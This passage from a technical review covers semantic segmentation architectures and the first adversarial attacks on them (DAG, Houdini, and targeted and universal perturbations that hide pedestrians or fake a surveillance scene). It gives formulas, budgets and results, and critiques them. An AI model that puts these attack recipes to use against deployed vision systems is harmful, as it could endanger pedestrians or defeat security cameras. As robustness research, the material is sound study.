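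The network also processes an image box by box rather than all at once. A separate program proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain objects, and the network segments the 50 most promising. The system combines the results by taking the highest score for each class at each pixel. An optional conditional random field (CRF) then adjusts the labels so that nearby pixels of similar colour tend to have the same one. The table gives IoU scores on the Pascal VOC 2012 test set, including those of DeepLab, a competing system.

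| System | Mean (mIoU) | Bicycle | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s | 62.2% | 34.2% | 37.4% |
| Deconvolution network | 69.6% | 42.6% | 52.9% |
| Deconvolution network with CRF | 70.5% | 41.9% | 55.0% |
| Deconvolution network averaged with FCN-8s, with CRF | 72.5% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| DeepLab with CRF | 71.6% | 54.5% | 50.4% |

Better upsampling may not explain all of the 7.4-point improvement over FCN-8s. The deconvolution network also processes each object in crops of several sizes, and Noh and colleagues trained it on 12,031 images, compared with 8,498 for FCN-8s. The scores for individual classes suggest that the crops mattered a great deal. The score for sofas, which are large and have simple outlines, rose the most, by 15.5 points. The score for bicycles, which have thin frames and wheels, rose by 8.4 points, only slightly more than the average.

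The box proposals present an attacker with the same difficulty as the older pipelines. Even with the boxes held fixed, the maximum at each pixel passes a class's gradient only to the highest-scoring crop.

### SegNet, U-Net and dilated convolution

SegNet, which Vijay Badrinarayanan, Alex Kendall and Roberto Cipolla introduced in 2015, also uses unpooling with remembered positions. It drops the large fully connected layers and segments the whole image in one pass. *High-Resolution Semantic Labeling with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) points out two limitations of mirrored designs: the networks rely on max pooling for the remembered positions, and they are roughly twice as deep as the corresponding FCN, which can make training harder.

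U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox designed for biomedical images in 2015, passes complete feature maps from the first half of the network to the second, instead of max-pooling positions. At each resolution, it concatenates these maps with the upsampled features, and convolutions combine the two sets. U-Net can therefore make more use of the fine detail in its early layers than an FCN, whose skip connections only add class scores together.

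DeepLab, which Liang-Chieh Chen and colleagues first described in 2014, loses less resolution to begin with. Two of its pooling layers no longer reduce the size of the map, so the scores have a stride of 8 instead of 32. This alone would shrink the receptive fields of the later layers, so DeepLab compensates with dilated convolution, which spreads a kernel's weights apart.

Suppose one layer keeps every second value of a signal, and the next applies a kernel $(a, b, c)$. The first output uses signal values 0, 2 and 4, and the second uses 2, 4 and 6. If the first layer keeps every value instead, the dilated kernel $(a, 0, b, 0, c)$ produces the same outputs and the ones in between, such as the output from values 1, 3 and 5. A kernel of size $k$ with dilation rate $d$ spans $k + (k-1)(d-1)$ positions. A kernel of size 3 spans 5 positions at a rate of 2 and 9 at a rate of 4, with no additional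 weights.

Long and colleagues had derived the same way of enlarging the kernel and tried a related method in preliminary experiments. They preferred learned upsampling with skip connections, which they found more effective and efficient. Dilation makes the output denser, but each kernel still skips the values between its weights, so it uses no finer detail than before. The larger maps also take longer to process.

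### What upsampling does to an attack

Ignoring padding, a network with a stride of 32 computes 16 × 32 = 512 score vectors for an image of 512 × 1024 pixels, each with one score per class, and interpolates 524,288 labels from them. With 19 classes, the vectors contain 9,728 scores, whereas the attacker can change 1,572,864 colour values. Because the labels depend on so few scores, neighbouring labels change together. This helps an attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible, since changing one score vector can change the labels of about a thousand pixels. These counts do not show how large a perturbation the attacker needs to change the scores.

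Interpolation also restricts an attacker who wants a particular false segmentation, because it links the scores of nearby pixels. In an example with two neighbouring score positions 32 pixels apart, the score for road is 6 higher than the score for pedestrian at the first position and 2 lower at the second. The interpolated difference falls by 0.25 per pixel, so the label changes from road to pedestrian after 24 pixels. If the attacker reduces the first difference from 6 to 2, the boundary moves to 16 pixels, and the eight pixels in between all become pedestrian. The attacker cannot relabel only the tenth pixel, because the difference changes linearly between the two positions.

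The restriction also holds with more than two classes. Between two neighbouring score positions in a row, the score of every class changes linearly, so the scores of any two classes can cross at most once. Each class can therefore have the highest score in only one continuous stretch of the gap. A pole 4 pixels wide with road on both sides cannot appear inside a gap, because road would need the highest score in two separate stretches. The pole could appear only around one of the score positions.

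A finely detailed false segmentation therefore needs the skip connections. In FCN-8s, they add scores from a map with a stride of 8, which has 64 × 128 = 8,192 positions for this image, so the scores are only 8 pixels apart. These scores have receptive fields of only 44 × 44 pixels, so the attacker has to create the finest details by changing colour values close to them. Networks like U-Net have learned layers at full resolution, so this spacing doesn't limit them.

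The gradient shows the same effect in reverse. The backward pass of a transposed convolution is an ordinary strided convolution, so it multiplies by $C$. Interpolating by a factor of 32 takes a kernel 64 pixels wide, so the gradient at each coarse score is a weighted sum of the errors at up to 4,096 pixels. If the attacker's target alternates between two classes from pixel to pixel, the errors largely cancel in that sum, and the rest of the network receives almost no signal about the pattern.

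### Uneven overlap and checkerboard patterns

Transposed convolutions can also add patterns to their output. With a kernel of size 3 and a stride of 2, each scaled copy of the kernel overlaps the next by one value. If all the inputs and weights are 1, the outputs away from the edges alternate between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the effects along the two axes multiply, so some outputs are four times as large as others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) identifies this uneven overlap as the main cause of the checkerboard patterns in images from many neural networks.

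Training can correct the imbalance in principle. For a kernel $(u, v, w)$ with a stride of 2, a constant input of 1 gives outputs that alternate between $v$ and $u + w$, so the pattern disappears if $v = u + w$. The kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5), which performs linear interpolation, meets this condition. Odena and colleagues report that such a balance is hard for networks to learn completely, particularly because many channels interact.

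A kernel size divisible by the stride gives every output the same number of contributions but does not rule out the checkerboard pattern. With a kernel $(a, b, c, d)$ and a stride of 2, the outputs for a constant input still alternate unless $a + c = b + d$. Odena and colleagues found milder patterns in networks whose kernel sizes were divisible by the stride. They recommend enlarging the map by repeating each value (nearest-neighbour interpolation) and then applying an ordinary convolution.

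The evidence comes from networks that generate images. When the last two layers were transposed convolutions, the images had patterns that repeated every 2 and every 4 pixels. When only the last layer was one, only the 2-pixel pattern remained, and with no transposed convolutions, both patterns disappeared. The patterns were present even before training, when the weights were random, so the layers themselves must have caused them. The comparisons are visual, without measurements, but the differences are clear.

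In segmentation, a checkerboard pattern in the scores is less visible because each pixel is labeled with its highest-scoring class. A weak pattern changes labels only where the top two classes are nearly tied, usually near boundaries. An adversarial perturbation could let the pattern change labels elsewhere by bringing the scores of two classes close together over a larger area.

Checkerboards also appear in the gradients that attackers use. The backward pass of an ordinary convolution is a transposed convolution, so a convolution with kernel size 3 and stride 2 sends gradient back to some inputs along four times as many paths as to others. When Odena and colleagues trained an image generator using gradients from a second network, the images had a strong 2-pixel pattern if the second network's first layer had a stride of 2, and a very mild one if the stride was 1. VGG-16 downsamples only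 in its pooling layers and has no strided convolutions, but Odena and colleagues attribute a less regular kind of high-frequency noise to max pooling.

They suggest that networks might be more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations if a few pixels have an outsized effect on the output, but they did not test this. The idea is more convincing for attacks that change only a few pixels. When every colour value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, an FGSM step raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so concentrating the same total on half of the pixels would not change the increase.

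### Kernel size and robustness

*Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) tests whether the choice of upsampling layer affects robustness. Their reasoning starts from the inserted zeros, which create high-frequency copies of everything in the signal that the kernel then has to remove. For example, a constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant 0.5 plus a rapid alternation of ±0.5 that was not in the original.

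The ideal kernel for this purpose is infinitely wide, and a larger kernel can approximate it better. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore expected transposed convolutions with kernels of 7 × 7 or larger to make predictions more stable. They also expected the gains to be limited, because very large kernels are hard to train and an upsampling layer also has to add detail that the coarse map lacks.

For segmentation, they used a network similar to U-Net, with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, as its first half. They trained it normally on Pascal VOC 2012 and changed only the upsampling layers. For the largest kernels, they usually added a 3 × 3 transposed convolution in parallel to preserve local detail. They also tested nearest-neighbour interpolation and pixel shuffle, which builds each 2 × 2 square of the larger map from four channels of the smaller one.

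The attacks were FGSM and SegPGD, a version of PGD that changes the relative weight of correctly and wrongly labelled pixels as it runs. The table shows mIoU on clean images and on images attacked with a budget of 8/255.

| Upsampling layer | Clean | FGSM | SegPGD, 3 steps | SegPGD, 20 steps | SegPGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution, 2 × 2 | 78.34% | 47.02% | 23.06% | 5.54% | 3.50% |
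| Transposed convolution, 3 × 3 | 78.45% | 47.33% | 23.37% | 6.78% | 5.02% |
| Transposed convolution, 7 × 7 | 78.92% | 49.24% | 26.53% | 7.17% | 4.37% |
| Transposed convolution, 11 × 11 with 3 × 3 | 79.33% | 51.25% | 27.49% | 7.08% | 3.77% |
| Pixel shuffle | 78.54% | 46.67% | 23.08% | 6.69% | 4.80% |
| Nearest neighbour | 78.40% | 46.08% | 22.82% | 7.65% | 5.40% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that large kernels make predictions more robust, but their results support this only for weak attacks. The 11 × 11 kernel leads the 2 × 2 kernel by 4.43 points at 3 steps and by 0.27 at 100. By then, pixel shuffle, nearest-neighbour interpolation and the 3 × 3 kernel score higher than the 11 × 11 kernel. A 17 × 17 kernel with a parallel 3 × 3 scores 3.51%, almost the same as the 2 × 2 kernel. Every network in the table is close to complete failure, and larger kernels have no consistent advantage.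 At most, the results show that an attack needs more steps to do the same damage to a network with large kernels.

Even 100 steps of SegPGD probably did not find the worst perturbations. For the 2 × 2 kernel, overall accuracy (apparently the share of correctly labelled pixels) rose from 23.72% after 20 steps to 27.93% after 100, while mIoU continued to fall. The combined attacks of Halmosi and colleagues did far more damage to other ordinarily trained networks at the same budget. Smaller budgets might have separated the designs better, because the networks would not all have scored so close to zero. The only attack at a smaller budget was FGSM at 1/255, under which the 11 × 11 kernel scored 58.04% and the 2 × 2 kernel 53.54%.

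Large kernels kept a small advantage after adversarial training, in which Agnihotri and colleagues used 3-step PGD to perturb half of each batch. Under 20 steps of SegPGD, these networks scored 9.39% with the 2 × 2 kernel and 10.77% with the 11 × 11 kernel and its parallel 3 × 3. Agnihotri and colleagues did not run the attack for more than 20 steps on these networks, and in the networks with ordinary training, a lead of similar size at 20 steps had almost disappeared by 100. They also give only one score for each design, so the 1.4-point difference could be partly due to variation between training runs.

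The paper also claims that larger kernels help only in the upsampling layers. With 2 × 2 upsampling kernels, enlarging the other convolutions in the second half of the network from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 lowered mIoU under 20 steps of SegPGD from 5.54% to 3.20%. However, those blocks also changed design, with different normalisation and activation layers, so kernel size may not have caused the drop. Within the new design, increasing the kernels from 7 × 7 to 11 × 11 lowered mIoU from 3.20% to 1.56% with 2 × 2 upsampling, but raised it from 1.64% to 2.86% with 3 × 3 upsampling.

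The differences were larger in image deblurring, where the output is a picture instead of a label map. Agnihotri and colleagues replaced the pixel shuffle layers of NAFNet, an image restoration network, with 11 × 11 transposed convolutions and parallel 3 × 3 ones. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where higher is better. The replacement raised this ratio from 5.95 to 9.55 dB under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, but lowered it by about 2 dB on clean images. CosPGD, an attack designed for pixel-wise tasks, gave nearly the same results. The largest kernel was not always the most robust, however, since after adversarial training the 11 × 11 version reached 10.92 dB, compared with 12.73 for pixel shuffle and 13.31 for a 7 × 7 version.

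## The first attacks on segmentation networks, 2017

Four papers from the spring and summer of 2017 applied adversarial perturbations to segmentation networks. The basic tools already existed, since one backward pass through an FCN gives the gradient of the loss summed over all pixels, and FGSM and its iterative versions turn that gradient into a perturbation. The open question was what an attack on a whole map of labels should aim for. One group tried to get as many pixels as possible misclassified, and another tried to lower mIoU itself. The other two papers, by four researchers at Bosch and the University of Freiburg, aimed for a false segmentation that still looks plausible, such as a street without its pedestrians.

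### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang et al., 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which starts by giving every pixel a false label. For each image, the attacker draws a random permutation $\pi$ of the classes that maps no class to itself, and a pixel of class $y_i$ gets the false label $y'_i = \pi(y_i)$. For example, all the dog pixels in an image might be labeled train, and all the person pixels sofa. The false map therefore has the same outlines as the true one. If each pixel had its own random label, the map would change from pixel to pixel, which an FCN's upsampling can hardly reproduce.

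The attack then repeats four steps.

1. Run the network on the current image and find the active set $\mathcal{A}$, which contains every pixel whose label is still correct. Stop if the set is empty or after 200 rounds.
2. Add up the gradients that raise the false class and lower the correct one at the active pixels:
$$r = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \big(\nabla_x z_{y'_i,i} - \nabla_x z_{y_i,i}\big)$$
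3. Rescale $r$ so that its largest entry is 0.5/255.
4. Add the rescaled $r$ to the image.

The final perturbation is the sum of all the rescaled steps, and the attacker clips the perturbed image to the valid range of colours.

The loss in step 2 is a difference of logits, $z_{y_i,i} - z_{y'_i,i}$, which the attack pushes down. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the correct class's logit and −1 with respect to the false class's, however confident the network is, so DAG gives every active pixel equal weight. It ignores the other pixels. An untargeted attack on the cross-entropy instead gives the most weight to pixels that are already wrong and the least to those furthest from changing.

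A pixel leaves the active set as soon as the network mislabels it, even if the predicted label is not the false label chosen for it. Suppose the logits at a dog pixel are 9 for dog, 4 for cow and 2 for train, and its chosen false label is train. After some rounds they might be 5, 5.5 and 4. The network now labels the pixel cow, so DAG drops it. If a later step changes the label back to dog, the pixel rejoins the set. Xie and colleagues describe the attack as finished when every pixel has the desired prediction, but the stopping rule only requires every prediction to be incorrect, so DAG is in effect an untargeted attack that uses the false labels for direction.

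The rescaling in step 3 also differs from FGSM, which moves every colour value by the same amount. DAG moves the value with the steepest gradient by 0.5/255 and the others in proportion, so most values move less. DAG has no fixed budget $\varepsilon$, and the size of the perturbation depends on how many rounds the image needs. In principle, 200 rounds could change a value by 100/255. Attacks on the FCN based on VGG-16 took 54 rounds on average, which could change a value by at most 27/255. In one example from Xie and colleagues, no value changed by as much as 10/255.

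They also measured the typical change to a pixel. They treated each change as a vector of three colours and took the root mean square of its length over the image, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. For the VGG-16 network this was 0.0029, or about 0.43/255 per colour value. An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255 is almost 19 times as large by the same measure. Rounding the image to whole steps of 1/255 would probably erase much of such a small perturbation. Xie and colleagues report that clipping to the valid range had little effect, but clipping alters the perturbation much less than rounding does.

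### How much of the segmentation survived

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 736 Pascal VOC images that Long and colleagues had used to compare their FCNs. The attack reduced the mIoU of FCN-VGG from 65.49% to 4.09% and that of an FCN based on AlexNet from 48.04% to 3.98%. Fewer than 1% of the images still had active pixels when the attack reached its limit of 200 rounds.

To check that the damage came from the pattern and not just from the amount of noise, they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which moved its values without changing them, and added the result to the same image. FCN-VGG scored 65.47% on these images, only 0.02 points below its score on clean ones.

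The 4.09% mean IoU is close to what would remain if DAG had reduced the IoU of every object class to zero and left the background mostly intact. For simplicity, Xie and colleagues ignored background pixels when they computed the perturbations, but Pascal VOC counts background as one of its 21 classes. If the other 20 classes all had an IoU of zero, a mean of 4.09% would require a background IoU of 21 × 4.09%, or about 86%. About three quarters of the pixels are background, so pixel accuracy in that case would still be roughly 65% to 75%.

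DAG thus showed that one small perturbation can make an FCN mislabel nearly all the objects in an image. It is unclear whether DAG could also have made the network mislabel the background, because in a large image those pixels would have added hundreds of thousands of gradients to the sum in step 2, and some would have opposed the gradients of the objects. Halmosi and colleagues later measured a complete collapse that included every pixel.

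Xie and colleagues also applied DAG to object detectors, where region proposals caused the same problem as in an attack on SDS. Faster R-CNN, a successor to R-CNN, proposes regions with a neural network and then classifies them. When they perturbed an image so that the proposed regions would be misclassified, the detector often proposed different regions and classified those correctly. They solved this by attacking about 3,000 overlapping regions per image instead of about 300, so that almost any new region lay within a few pixels of one they had attacked. For a version of Faster R-CNN based on VGG-16, the attack reduced mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, from 69.14% to 5.92%. An attack can evidently overcome a proposal stage, at least if the attacker can compute gradients for the classifier behind it.

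### Perturbations computed on another network

DAG also gave the first broad set of transfer results for segmentation. The table shows mIoU on the same 736 images, and each column is a network under attack. The second VGG-16 FCN has the same design as the first but was trained on a somewhat larger set. ResNet-101 is a newer and much deeper classifier than VGG-16.

| Perturbation computed on | FCN, AlexNet | FCN, VGG-16 | Second FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLab, VGG-16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
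|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.04% | 65.49% | 67.09% | 70.72% | 76.11% |
| FCN, AlexNet | 3.98% | 64.82% | 66.54% | 70.18% | 75.45% |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 46.21% | 4.09% | 16.36% | 45.16% | 73.98% |
| Both, added together | 4.83% | 4.23% | 17.59% | 43.95% | 73.26% |

The perturbations worked well on a retrained copy of the same design but hardly at all on other designs. The exception was DeepLab with VGG-16, which lost 25.56 points to perturbations generated on the VGG-16 FCN. DeepLab with ResNet-101 lost only 2.13 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that a perturbation is closely tied to the network's architecture, but the networks' initial weights may also explain part of the result. Networks of this period usually started from the published weights of an ImageNet classifier, so two networks based on VGG-16 probably had many similar features from the start. The experiment cannot separate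 the effect of those similar features from the effect of having the same layers.

The same pattern appeared between segmentation and detection. On a different set of 687 images, perturbations from the VGG-16 FCN lowered the VGG-16 detector's mean average precision from 68.88% to 56.33%, and perturbations from the detector lowered the FCN's mIoU from 54.87% to 43.06%. Both drops are larger than most drops between segmentation networks of different designs.

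Adding perturbations together produced one image that misled several networks at once (last row of the table). Xie and colleagues infer that perturbations from different network designs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that each has little effect on the network that the other misleads. The sum of four perturbations, two from detectors and two from FCNs, reduced the score of an unrelated ResNet-101 detector from 80.20% to 64.52%, a drop of 15.7 points, compared with 3.1 to 6.3 points for the four separately. The test used only 110 images, and the sum is a larger perturbation than any of its parts.

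DAG's stopping rule may have limited how well its attacks transfer to other networks. It drops each pixel as soon as the label changes, so many pixels end up barely past the decision boundary, and a slightly different network could easily classify them correctly. Later transfer attacks address this problem.

### Houdini and the task's own metric

People usually judge a segmentation by its mIoU. Because mIoU depends only on the final labels, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as with the keep-or-discard decisions in SDS. Attackers therefore have to use a surrogate, such as DAG's logit difference or cross-entropy, which is a smooth loss that they hope will rise as mIoU falls.

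Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a surrogate with the task's own measure of error built in. Let $y$ be the correct label map, $\hat{y}$ the predicted one, and $g(x, y)$ the score that the network gives to a whole map. With $\Delta = g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y})$, the loss is

$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\Delta < \gamma\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y),$$

where $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution and $\ell$ is the task loss, which for segmentation could be one minus the mIoU. The prediction is by definition the map with the highest score, so $\Delta$ is never positive. The probability is 0.5 when the two maps tie, 0.84 when $\Delta = -1$ and 0.98 when $\Delta = -2$. Houdini therefore lies between half the task loss and the whole of it, and it approaches the task loss as the network grows more confident in a wrong prediction.

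Unlike mIoU, this loss has a simple derivative. With respect to the predicted map's score it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta^2/2}\, \ell(\hat{y}, y),$$

and with respect to the correct map's score it is the same with a minus sign. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired map and reduces the loss. In an untargeted attack, Cisse and colleagues allow any alternative map to take the place of $y$, such as the one with the second-highest score.

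Houdini's formula gives some reason to doubt that it steers an attack towards lower mIoU. The task loss appears in the derivative only as a multiplier. If the attacker computes one mIoU for the whole map, this multiplier is the same for every pixel, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. It then has no effect on an attack with normalised steps, such as the one that Cisse and colleagues describe for human pose estimation. Such an attack follows a difference of scores, much as in DAG, but with less weight on large differences. Cisse and colleagues do not specify how they combine pixel scores into the score of a map, and a per-pixel version of the loss would at least weight pixels differently from cross-entropy.

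Cisse and colleagues tested the loss on Cityscapes with Dilation10, a network with dilated convolutions. They compared the size of the perturbation needed when attacking with this loss and with the training loss, cross-entropy. The table gives the root mean square change when mIoU had fallen by half and when the attack ended, either by converging or by reaching 300 iterations.

| Attack | Cross-entropy, halfway | Houdini, halfway | Cross-entropy, end | Houdini, end |
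|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini halved mIoU with a perturbation about 30% smaller, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of the targeted attack. Cisse and colleagues do not report each attack's final mIoU, so a smaller perturbation at the end could also mean less damage. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted *Houdini*, one reviewer thought the two losses performed similarly and another saw no "huge difference" on the image tasks.

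Houdini's gains were clearer in pose estimation, where a network marks the positions of a person's joints. After 100 iterations, Cisse and colleagues reduced the share of correctly located joints from 89.4% to 0.57% with Houdini, and to 24.12% with the training loss. That loss, a squared error on heat maps, is less closely tied to the final score than cross-entropy is to correct pixel labels. For segmentation, there is little evidence of any benefit beyond a modest reduction in perturbation size.

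Their demonstrations of targeted attacks attracted more interest. In one, the network produced the segmentation of a different street scene, and in another, the outline of a minion, a cartoon character. These are single examples with no success rate given, but they show that the false map need not resemble the input or even a street. The targeted attacks needed larger perturbations, which ended up about four times the size of the untargeted ones.

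### Building a target map

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, aimed to remove every person from the segmentation of a street scene and leave the rest unchanged. This is subtler than producing a map in the shape of a cartoon character, which would alert anyone who looked at the output.

The attack builds its target map from the network's own prediction on the clean image, because an attacker would not have human labels. Each pixel labelled as a person takes the label of the nearest pixel that is not a person, and all other pixels keep their labels. If four person pixels lie in a row between road on the left and pavement on the right, the left two become road and the right two become pavement. A pedestrian's feet tend to turn into road and the head into whatever is behind it. The result is a believable scene with smooth regions,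 which also suit a network that interpolates its labels from coarse scores.

The attack was targeted PGD on the average cross-entropy, without a random start and in steps of 1/255. The rule for the number of steps gave about 12 at a budget of 10/255. The attacked network was an FCN-8s with an mIoU of 55.5% on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 512 pixels.

With a budget of about 10/255, the attack hid more than 85% of person pixels and left more than 97% of the others unchanged, on average over the validation images. Both percentages compare the network's output with its own prediction before the attack, whether or not that prediction was right. This suits the attacker's purpose, because a pedestrian the network had already missed needs no hiding, and a background mistake that was already there will not raise suspicion.

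Fischer and colleagues also tested only the part of the perturbation that lay on the people. Most person pixels stayed hidden in their example, and across the dataset the background was preserved better than with the full perturbation. Fewer people disappeared at small budgets, but this difference disappeared at larger ones. They conclude that the noise on the people causes most of the effect. The test probably understates what an attacker could achieve by changing only those pixels, because they optimised the perturbation for the whole image before cutting most of it away. It also doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve by changing only the pixels outside the people.

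### Conflict between pixels

The same four researchers took on a harder problem in Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. They looked for a single perturbation that would produce the desired segmentation even on images that weren't used to create it. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found universal perturbations for image classifiers the year before, but theirs were untargeted.

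Metzen and colleagues had a reason to think that targeted adversarial perturbations might not exist for segmentation. The receptive fields of different output pixels overlap heavily, so the attacker cannot choose a perturbation for each pixel independently. A pattern that makes the network label one pixel as road may make it harder to get another labeled as sky.

Cross-entropy makes the conflict needlessly worse. Even after a pixel has its target label, the loss keeps falling as that label's probability rises, so the pixel continues to contribute to the gradient. Suppose a colour value affects eleven pixels. Ten already have the target label with a probability of 0.8, and raising the colour value by one small unit raises their target logits by one unit each. The eleventh has a target probability of only 0.1, and the same change lowers its target logit by one unit. For a target label $t_i$,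 the derivative of the loss with respect to its own logit is $p_{t_i,i} - 1$. The first ten pixels therefore contribute 10 × (−0.2) = −2.0 to the slope of the loss, and the eleventh contributes +0.9. The sum is −1.1, so the attacker raises the colour value and pushes the only pixel that still needs to change further from its target.

To prevent this, Metzen and colleagues set the loss to zero at every pixel that has its target label with a confidence above a threshold $\tau$, which they fixed at 0.75. A class with a probability above 0.75 is always the predicted class, so the loss becomes

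$$L_\tau = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[p_{t_i,i} \le 0.75\big]\, \log p_{t_i,i}.$$

In the example, the ten settled pixels drop out of the loss, the slope becomes +0.9, and the attacker lowers the colour value. This reduces the network's confidence in the labels of those ten pixels. Any pixel whose confidence falls to 0.75 or below re-enters the loss, and in later steps its term pushes the prediction back towards its label.

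DAG's active set works on the same principle but drops pixels earlier. DAG needs only one wrong label at each pixel of one image, so it can drop a pixel once the label has changed. A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has not seen, and pixels with a safety margin are more likely to keep the target label on those images. Metzen and colleagues report no results without the threshold, so it is unclear how much of their success depends on it. Later attacks on segmentation use more elaborate pixel weights to deal with the same conflict.

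### One perturbation for every image

Metzen and colleagues considered two kinds of target. A static target is the same segmentation for every image, which would suit an attacker who wants a surveillance camera's output to show an empty room during a burglary. A dynamic target changes with the scene, which is necessary if the camera is moving. For this they used the same map as Fischer and colleagues, which replaces people with their nearest surroundings and leaves everything else in place.

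To compute the universal perturbation $\Xi$, they average the gradient over $m$ training images at each step:

$$\Xi^{(n+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\Xi^{(n)} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(\theta, x^{(k)} + \Xi^{(n)}, t^{(k)}\big)\Big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is a training image, $t^{(k)}$ is its target map, and $\operatorname{Clip}_\varepsilon$ keeps every entry within the budget. They used 60 steps of size 1/255. The procedure requires no human labels, because the network's predictions supply the dynamic targets and any segmentation can serve as the static one. Once the attacker has $\Xi$, attacking a new image only requires adding $\Xi$ to it, without running the network.

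The perturbation has as many free values as an image has colour values, over 1.5 million, so it can overfit to the training images. For the dynamic target, Metzen and colleagues reduced this risk by optimising a square of 512 × 512 pixels and tiling it across the 1024 × 512 image, which halves the number of free values. Each value in the square receives the average gradient from the two places where it appears. They did not tile the perturbation for the static target, where it has to make the network predict different classes in different parts of the image.

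The attacked network was again an FCN-8s, this time with an mIoU of 64.8%. The table shows the results on validation images that were not used to compute the perturbation.

| Budget | Static target: pixels matching the false scene | Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic target: other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5/255 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10/255 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
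| 20/255 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

For the static target, Metzen and colleagues picked an arbitrary segmentation from Cityscapes and used all 2,975 training images. With the perturbation limited to 10/255, 91.0% of the pixels in unseen images took the target's labels, compared with 92.7% in the training images, so overfitting was slight. To a human viewer, the original street still clearly dominated the picture.

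The lower figures in that column are harder to interpret. Cityscapes images share a layout, with road at the bottom and buildings, trees and sky above, so two unrelated scenes will agree on many pixels without any attack. Metzen and colleagues describe the target as having nothing in common with the input scenes, and they do not report this baseline agreement. Some unknown part of the 60.9% at 2/255 must come from the shared layout, though the layout can hardly account for 91.0%.

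At 20/255, the perturbation looks like a faint drawing of the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues fed it to the network without any photograph, the predicted segmentation strongly resembled the target. They suggest, without having tested it, that the attack exploits a normally useful ability that networks learn, which is to recognise objects at low contrast, as in fog or shade. This ability may allow a low-contrast pattern to override the high-contrast street behind it.

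### Hiding pedestrians in unseen images

The dynamic target has two goals of very different size, because pedestrians cover far fewer pixels than everything else. Metzen and colleagues balanced them with a weight $\omega$. If $O$ is the set of pixels that the network originally labelled as pedestrian and $\ell_i$ is the loss of pixel $i$ for its target label, the loss is

$$L^\omega = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\omega \sum_{i \in O} \ell_i + (1-\omega) \sum_{i \notin O} \ell_i\Big).$$

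In an image where pedestrians occupy 1% of the pixels, an unweighted loss gives the rest of the scene 99 times as much total weight as the pedestrians. Setting $\omega = 0.99$ makes the two totals equal, and $\omega = 0.9999$ gives the pedestrians about 100 times as much as the rest. The next table shows the effect on validation images at 10/255.

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
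|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Without the weight, the attack mostly preserves the background and leaves more than half of the pedestrian pixels visible. Metzen and colleagues set the weight to 0.9999 for their main results.

Even with 86% of the other pixels preserved, the perturbation would change the labels of about 73,000 of them in a 1024 × 512 image with 1% pedestrians, or 15 for each of the roughly 4,800 pedestrian pixels it hid. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely at the segmentation would probably become suspicious, because its regions are visibly patchy. In their tests, perturbations computed for a single image hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly, in line with the 97% of background that Fischer and colleagues had preserved with the same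 budget. Most of the unwanted changes therefore come from using one perturbation for every scene.

The attack missed some pedestrians for different reasons at different perturbation budgets. At 2/255 and 5/255, the perturbation was too weak, hiding only 40% and 93% of pedestrian pixels even on the training images. At 10/255, it hid almost all pedestrian pixels on the training images but 92% on new images, which suggests overfitting. More training images and smaller tiles both helped, but smaller tiles also damaged the background more. Doubling the budget to 20/255 raised the share of hidden pixels on new images by only one percentage point.

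At 10/255, the perturbation preserved only 87% of the background on the training images, almost the same as on new images, so overfitting cannot explain the loss. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the tiled perturbation is too restricted or that their optimisation was too simple, and they expect better attacks to preserve more of the background.

### Other cities and another network

The perturbations also worked against the same FCN-8s on images from CamVid, an older collection of street scenes, without any adjustment. With the static perturbation, the network gave 78% of pixels the labels of the false scene. The dynamic one hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved the labels of 79.6% of the others.

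Changing the network had a much greater effect. Metzen and colleagues added the static perturbation to Cityscapes images and gave them to PSPNet, a newer and more accurate design. Its IoU with the human labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, which would be a success for an untargeted attack. But its output did not match the false scene, with an IoU of only 9.5% between the two. Cordts and colleagues got about the same score against the true labels with a fixed prediction that ignored the image.

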